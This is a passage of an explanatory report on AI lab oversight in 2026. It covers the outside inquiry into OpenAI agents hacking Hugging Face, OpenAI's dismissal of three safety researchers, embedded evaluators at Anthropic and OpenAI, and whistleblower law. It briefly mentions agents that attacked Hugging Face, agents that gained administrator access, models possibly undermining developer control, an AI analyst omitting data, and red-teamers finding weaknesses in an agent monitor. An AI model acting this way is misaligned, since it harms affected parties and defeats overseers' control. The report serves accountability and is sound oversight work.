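OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators responded by correcting errors and changing some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, although it drew partly on their work. Both reports came out on 26 August, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The investigators therefore had no chance to challenge OpenAI's findings before publication, even though OpenAI could take account of theirs before the public saw them.

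In a footnote, the investigators explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

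The investigators deserve credit for disclosing their concern about future access and for being frank about the weaknesses of their own methods. But that concern would be more likely to soften their criticism of OpenAI than of themselves, and readers cannot tell which passages it affected. The investigators also rarely had to judge OpenAI's conduct, because its safeguards and its response were outside the investigation's scope.

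Some LessWrong readers thought these terms disqualified the report. One wrote that it "would not have been called independent in any other industry", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to cooperate next time. This reader praised the investigators' work but objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry while restricting it so tightly. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not agree to it. Another reader argued that the investigators should have asked for the earlier logs that might explain how the agents began to cooperate, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

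The investigators were much more positive about OpenAI. They thanked its staff for being "very forthcoming" at a busy time and said the exercise set an excellent precedent. While OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, they spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received data that companies rarely show outsiders.

If the outside investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that account disappointing. He wrote that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. He thought the outside report was far more revealing about how the agents had behaved. The inquiry was worth having on that subject, despite its terms. It could not make up for OpenAI's silence on its own decisions,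 because the agreement had excluded those decisions from the inquiry.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. Investigators with that access could study why agents misbehaved as well as what they did. They would still need employees to explain the records and point out what was missing. Employees may be more careful about talking to outsiders after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that, according to one of them, involved contact with METR.

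## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after the investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR during the inquiry. It also dismissed Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny wrongdoing and say the company's reasons were a pretext.

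### The dispute in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

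An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote to staff on 7 October that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The next day the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, posted the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed the board's Safety and Security Committee, the staff Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

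OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). By the end of the month, twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Neither side appears to have published anything in November or early December that would settle the dispute.

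### What the researchers say

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI gave one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and did not identify the messages it objected to. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the inquiry while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

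Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, so that people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he discussed the work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

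Wang's case differs because the reason she says OpenAI gave her does not involve outsiders. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

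Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI can hardly dismiss all 394 of its employees who signed a petition for pacing, but Wang was more prominent than most of them. She warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The three also responded to rumours. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking it and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard allegations about a memo meant for the board, but say OpenAI never raised these with them.

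Their letter made three main requests. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also asked it to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, as long as it relies on monitoring for safety, and to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and still planned to bring in outside evaluators.

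### What the public evidence can settle

OpenAI has not said what the information was, who received it or which rules the researchers broke. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests at least some of the violations involved such work, which partly fits what Korbak says he heard. OpenAI's wording does not show whether he sent METR a harmless clarification or a valuable secret.

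The researchers' accounts are more specific, and OpenAI could contradict them with documents if they were false. But the researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct, and they have not published any messages either. OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for saying little. Employers rarely publish evidence about individual staff, partly to protect their privacy and partly because the dispute might end up in court.

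Wang's account would probably be the easiest to check, because a request to IT and a report to an executive normally leave dated records. Balesni's managers could confirm whether he consulted them and what he showed them. For Korbak, an investigator would need his messages to METR and the version of the policy in force when he sent each one. METR also has the messages, but NPR reported that it declined to comment on the dismissals. Because METR depends on OpenAI for access, its refusal to comment isn't evidence for either side.

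It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The researchers' claim of a pretext would be much stronger if OpenAI usually gave people a warning for similar violations, and weaker if it had dismissed product engineers for the same conduct.

It is not publicly known whether anyone independent of OpenAI's managers reviewed the decision. The Safety and Security Committee seems the obvious body to do so, but the contract that defines its powers is not public, so it is unclear whether they cover dismissing a safety researcher. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs currently control how much outsiders find out when something goes wrong.

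### When sharing information is the job

An employee who works with outside evaluators has to tell them things the company normally keeps secret. In 2025, for example, METR asked Anthropic whether training had penalised a model for writing down bad intentions. A useful answer to such a question would include which training runs were affected, for how long and how strongly, and a competitor might also want those details.

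The employee could ask a manager to approve each answer. That is safe for the employee, but it is slow and lets managers control what the evaluator hears. The employee could instead answer directly, relying on a general instruction to cooperate, but a manager who later dislikes the evaluator's report could decide that one of the answers went too far. Many employees would answer vaguely, which is unlikely to get them dismissed but gives the evaluator little information.

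The company has a conflict of interest because it writes the rule, interprets it and chooses when to enforce it. It may enforce the rule honestly, but employees cannot be sure of that in advance. Enron had to ask Arthur Andersen to move a partner who had been critical off its audit, whereas a lab can dismiss its own employee. An employee who upsets the lab can lose a salary and a career there, which is more than the access an outside evaluator may lose.

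Labs still need confidentiality rules. A researcher who gives away trade secrets, or security details that could help an attacker, should not escape punishment by calling it safety work. To protect both sides, a lab could make a written list of what its contact may share without asking, name someone who must answer other requests within a day, and log everything the contact sends. In a dispute, a director could compare the log with the list. Setting such rules would have been harder in the Hugging Face inquiry, which nobody had planned for, but OpenAI could have updated the list as the investigators' questions changed.

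### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team whom it dismissed in April 2024. According to his account, relayed in Mowshowitz's essay *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also told him that it dismissed him instead of warning him because of a separate memo he had written about the company's security. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

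If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI treated the sharing as a reason for dismissal only after he had angered managers over something else. Vague or rarely enforced rules are dangerous because a company can later use them against someone it wants to remove. But his account gives only one side, as do those of the researchers dismissed in 2026.

OpenAI's exit agreements caused another dispute the following month. After the public learned that former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares, OpenAI said it would drop those terms and release most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were able to criticise the company by name within about a week of losing their jobs. Ending the agreements made it easier for people to speak after leaving, but it did not protect current employees from dismissal.

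In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details about what was wrong. This makes the letter hard for outsiders to assess, though the agreements would have made it difficult for the signatories to give more.

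### Which protections cover an outside evaluator?

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and would probably cover all three researchers. Other laws cover more employees, but each protects only disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients.

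| Protection | Whom an employee may tell | What the information must concern |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for AI developers |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | A suspected violation of law |
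| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal) | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (federal) | The SEC | A possible violation of securities law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 (federal) | Federal agencies, Congress or managers | Suspected fraud, mainly at listed companies |

None of these laws lists a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient. The subject matter of Korbak's messages probably wouldn't qualify either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who explains a gap in a transcript is usually not reporting such a risk.

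Section 1102.5 protects people even when reporting problems is part of their job, which is useful for safety reviewers. But a lab can make its models harder to monitor without breaking any law. The section also does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality, and OpenAI might argue that this exception applies.

Balesni might have a stronger claim based on what he told people inside OpenAI. SB 53 could protect him if he warned executives that less monitorable models created a danger of the kind the law covers, and had reasonable cause to believe it. If he could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would presumably rely on its findings about sensitive information, and a court would then examine evidence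 that the public has not seen.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. The channel could help an employee who finds a hidden danger, but it would not have helped Korbak in his work with METR, because everyone involved knew who he was and what his job required.

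The law can therefore protect an employee who reports a problem to the government but not one who reports it to the evaluator hired to look for such problems. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who saw a manager mislead METR about such a risk could probably report it to the attorney general. But SB 53 would not protect the employee from dismissal for writing to METR instead to correct the statement.

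Labs' policies leave much the same gap. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation against people who report problems in good faith, but it relies mainly on internal channels and government agencies. Anthropic promised in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise protects criticism but does not specify which confidential details an employee may give an evaluator.

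The employees' letter of June 2024, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR could be such an organisation. This proposal is closer to the protection that is missing, but Korbak was answering an evaluator's questions openly, as his employer had asked, and he may not have had any concern to report. He would have needed protection for ordinary cooperation as well as for whistleblowing.

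## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the same autumn as the dismissals, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices. These embedded evaluators work for another organisation, but the lab, at least in principle, gives them access close to an employee's. An evaluator who can read a lab's records directly depends less on someone like Korbak to explain them. But the evaluator still works on the lab's computers, and the lab has a say in what the public learns.

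Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested models too late, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can examine those by testing the finished model.

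### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026) quotes this pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers that METR is not.

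Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedded evaluators, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

Companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could arguably keep this pledge by hiring a firm to run a few tests, without letting outsiders see its internal systems.

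The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI announced its own programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly met the Accord commitments but clearly did not fulfil the promise.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

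Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic announced the agreement on 18 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, and will also assess the models' alignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

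Accenture can supply far more people than a small nonprofit, and it has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic. But Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. When the SEC judges whether a financial auditor is independent, it considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared interest. Accenture and Anthropic's joint investment of at least $2 billion looks like such an interest. Accenture would also have to explain a damning report on Claude to its own staff and clients who use it.

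Anthropic acknowledged the problem with payment. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had also started work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, workspace, and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information falls into one of them.

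Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. An evaluator from Hugging Face would bring the company's experience of being attacked by AI agents, though the company also has commercial interests in AI.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ, and OpenAI gives each organisation access according to its task.

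| Organisation | What it will examine | What OpenAI will let it use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models at different stages of training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity, which it will analyse with its own software |
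| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success at tasks | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and written safety arguments |

OpenAI chose the broad subjects and the training run, but METR can choose its own priorities, searches and experiments within that run. METR has also tentatively agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again. The terms let METR look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which are the evidence needed to measure a shared blind spot.

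Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that helps correct a training run should not later judge whether the run was safe.

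Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI had to approve each of them, and could screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. They will be able to read models' full written reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

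Transluce wrote that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepted the pilot as a first step. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### What the evaluators may learn and publish

The two programmes differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". Under these rules, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

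After the October dismissals, one advantage of a list of approved employees is that people on it can answer an evaluator's questions with less fear that a manager will later object to the conversation itself. But an engineer who is not on the list cannot tell an evaluator about a problem without first letting the company know about the conversation, so some of the people with the most to report would probably stay silent.

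Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but a true statement can stay secret if no record exists and OpenAI declines to confirm it.

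Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She said none of them could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. That could be a serious gap, because before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's leaders did not know how significant one team's observations were. An evaluator who could search staff messages might find such an observation before it was overlooked.

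OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that the industry has no standards for this kind of work. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. Her description and Von Arx's complaint could both be true, since an evaluator can have deep access to a few systems and none to the rest.

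The labs also differ in how they limit publication.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing", according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Equipment | Anthropic's equipment and workspace | Tools and computing power from OpenAI | OpenAI's devices and computing power, with some of Transluce's own tools |
| What the lab may redact | Information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
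| Other limits | No veto over findings | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's last restriction removes much of the benefit of access to an unreleased model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and evaluators working under these terms could not have published results about it. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access or redactions to it. Because the committee has no known staff of its own, an unredacted report that managers did not write could be more useful to it than a public one.

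In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of them, evaluators should give companies time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that a model is already unsafe, because people may need to know about that while the company is still using the model.

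Neither lab appears to have given evaluators a right to stay. Transluce's summary of its terms does not cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Even if the pilot runs to the end, Transluce will want OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment in 2027, so it will be negotiating for that assessment while writing its first report about OpenAI.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

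On 5 November METR published the results of its autumn work inside Anthropic, where it examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly half a year's work for one person.

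METR studied test results for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the number of employees, staff surveys and records of how much the company used AI. It also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

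The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models might have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or other companies might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

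METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Brinsa noted that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, such as those with clear answers. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

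METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation at the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4 times. The benchmark figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether AI has doubled the company's pace, the point at which Anthropic's policy can require a full external review.

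Evidence from inside Anthropic might help settle the question, but the public cannot see most of it. METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, because competitors would learn where to spend their money from a chart showing how much one training method improved a model.

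METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because the conclusion depends on METR's judgement and nobody outside the two organisations can check how sound it was. Readers could more easily have trusted METR to report evidence that pointed clearly in one direction.

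Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October limit redactions to set categories, so METR may have done this work under an older agreement that allowed more redactions. The work started a month before Amodei's pledge. The next assessment will better show whether the new terms let readers see more.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Those were presumably Claude models, so Claude probably helped METR measure how quickly Claude was improving. This seems less risky than having GPT-5.6 Sol read the Hugging Face transcripts, because an analyst can check a calculation on benchmark scores more easily than a judgement about whether an agent meant to deceive someone. A model could still leave out some data, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in that inquiry. METR could reduce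 the risk by having another company's model repeat the most important calculations inside Anthropic's offices, if Anthropic allowed it.

### Testing both programmes against the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity. They know what evaluators need, but their organisations would benefit if labs accepted the conditions.

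Under the first condition, an evaluator must have full editorial control, no other significant business with the lab and no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture does not meet this condition because it has a large Claude Code contract. METR and Transluce come much closer because neither accepts payment for this work, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still remove information from the two evaluators' reports.

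Both labs do better on the second condition, having several evaluators with different expertise. The four organisations evaluating OpenAI will examine its training, tests and monitoring, and the internal workings of its models. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators say publicly where they disagree, which would help readers most if METR and Apollo reached different conclusions about the same monitors.

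The forum wants evaluators to communicate directly with the board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. It would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's agreement gives Transluce that access to the board but allows much broader redactions, since "other non-public information" could cover nearly anything an evaluator sees. Anthropic's set categories for redaction are closer to what the forum asked for, but an evaluator has little protection if the company interprets them broadly.

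The fourth condition in the letter is protection from retaliation, including vindictive lawsuits and the loss of funding when a lab dislikes the findings. Transluce's right to complain to the Safety and Security Committee might help in a dispute over access, but it would not cover legal costs. A shared fund, like the one in the Gujarat pollution experiment, could keep an evaluator's funding going.

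Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own senior risk staff, including candid one-to-one conversations. Anthropic says METR now has something similar, while Transluce says it does not have this at OpenAI. On this condition, Anthropic's programme is stronger.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts with the purpose of an embedded evaluation, which is to verify or disprove a specific safety claim made by a lab and report the result publicly. Apollo warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

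Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design, with four claims to test. One is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Apollo could disprove this with one clear example, but could not easily prove it. If evaluators read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and found no attempts, they could reasonably conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. But if OpenAI had a million transcripts, several hundred could still contain attempts. Apollo would need to say how many transcripts it had checked and how well its readers recognise an attempt.

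OpenAI's programme meets Apollo's demand for specific, testable claims better than METR's November assessment did, because METR was estimating a speed. It is harder to tell whether the findings will influence OpenAI's decisions, since Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to delay a release or respond to a finding.

The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. It recommends starting with alignment, the monitoring of a lab's internal agents, and the controls over what those agents may do. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and monitoring, but none focuses on the controls, which is surprising given that agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems in July.

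### The objections to METR

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, but most of the objections still apply. The most serious is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR says some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

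METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the conflict remains. Anthropic could extend its ban on close personal relationships from full external reviews of its risk reports to all evaluators embedded at the company. The ban would still not address weaker professional ties, which may be unavoidable while so few people have the necessary skills.

Gyges objects that METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. METR uses these donations for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them could affect the rest of its work. Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The charity funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the charity expected the money to reach METR,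 but admits having no proof.

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the RAND grant was part of this, it made up about 14% of the total. METR could therefore probably survive without any single lab's help. Money from donors who own Anthropic shares is still a reason for caution, though it is a less direct financial tie than Anthropic's payments to Accenture.

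The objection about staffing is harder to answer. METR had about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people inside Anthropic would be around a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they cannot follow everything Anthropic does. METR's new funding will let it hire, but it may have to recruit from the same small group of people who have worked at the labs or know people who work there.

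Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave. This difference is the biggest weakness in Amodei's comparison with banking. Legal power isn't enough by itself, since the government examiners inside JPMorgan did not follow up on its new risk model, but they could at least have demanded answers.

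In November, METR said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, though Anthropic had not said so. This is some evidence that METR will contradict its host. But Anthropic may not have minded much, because a finding of rapid acceleration supported a case Amodei had already made. He had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A METR report that Anthropic had ignored its own safeguards to meet a launch date would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

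Mowshowitz was less hostile to OpenAI's programme than Gyges was to Anthropic's. He called the four organisations good choices and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he worried that the company was retreating from Altman's promise, and he reported that former OpenAI safety researchers had found the conditions unacceptable.

### What internal reviewers can gain from outsiders

Outside evaluators can test the tools that a lab's own reviewers use every day. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's security staff could use those findings to decide how much to trust the monitor when it flags nothing unusual. Goodfire and Transluce also bring some of their own tools, which may catch faults that OpenAI's tools share with the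 models they test.

Outside evaluators can also help internal reviewers who have lost an argument. If a lab's reviewers think a test is too weak but a manager disagrees, an outsider who agrees with the reviewers can tell the directors, and perhaps the public. This works only if the outsider can speak to those reviewers without the manager choosing who takes part.

Giving more people access to a lab's secrets creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Working on the lab's own devices reduces this risk, but the lab can then see or limit what evaluators do on them. If the agreement allows it, an evaluator could keep a separate copy of its notes and methods so that it still has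 a record of the assessment after losing access to the building.

Outsiders cannot take over the daily work of review. OpenAI's agents already do more work than its researchers, and a team that stays for six weeks will miss almost all of what they do in a year. The company's own staff have to notice odd results day to day, keep the records and have the authority to stop the work. Embedded evaluators also need these staff to tell them where to look. If a lab cut its own safety staff because outsiders had arrived, the outsiders would have less information to draw on and fewer people to ask.

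The forum's letter says that embedded evaluations should add to public information and access for independent researchers, not replace them. Transluce makes the same point about its own pilot. Researchers who don't sign an agreement with a lab see less of its work, but they can publish their evidence in full, and others can try to replicate their findings.

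## Proposals and laws for internal audit at AI labs

Outside evaluators usually stay at a lab for weeks or months and examine subjects negotiated with the company. An internal audit team is permanent, chooses its own subjects and reports to the board. Researchers have proposed such teams for AI labs since at least 2023. Their proposals describe reporting lines and access to information in detail, but barely cover the models and computing power auditors would need.

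### Schuett's case for an audit team

Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find weak risk management before it leads to harm, and could tell directors how far to trust what managers report. Having a team would also show regulators and business partners that the lab takes risk seriously. Employees who saw misconduct could report it to an auditor who does not answer to managers, and could include confidential details they could not safely send outside the company. In a survey Schuett cites, 86% of 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society agreed that AI labs should have such a team.

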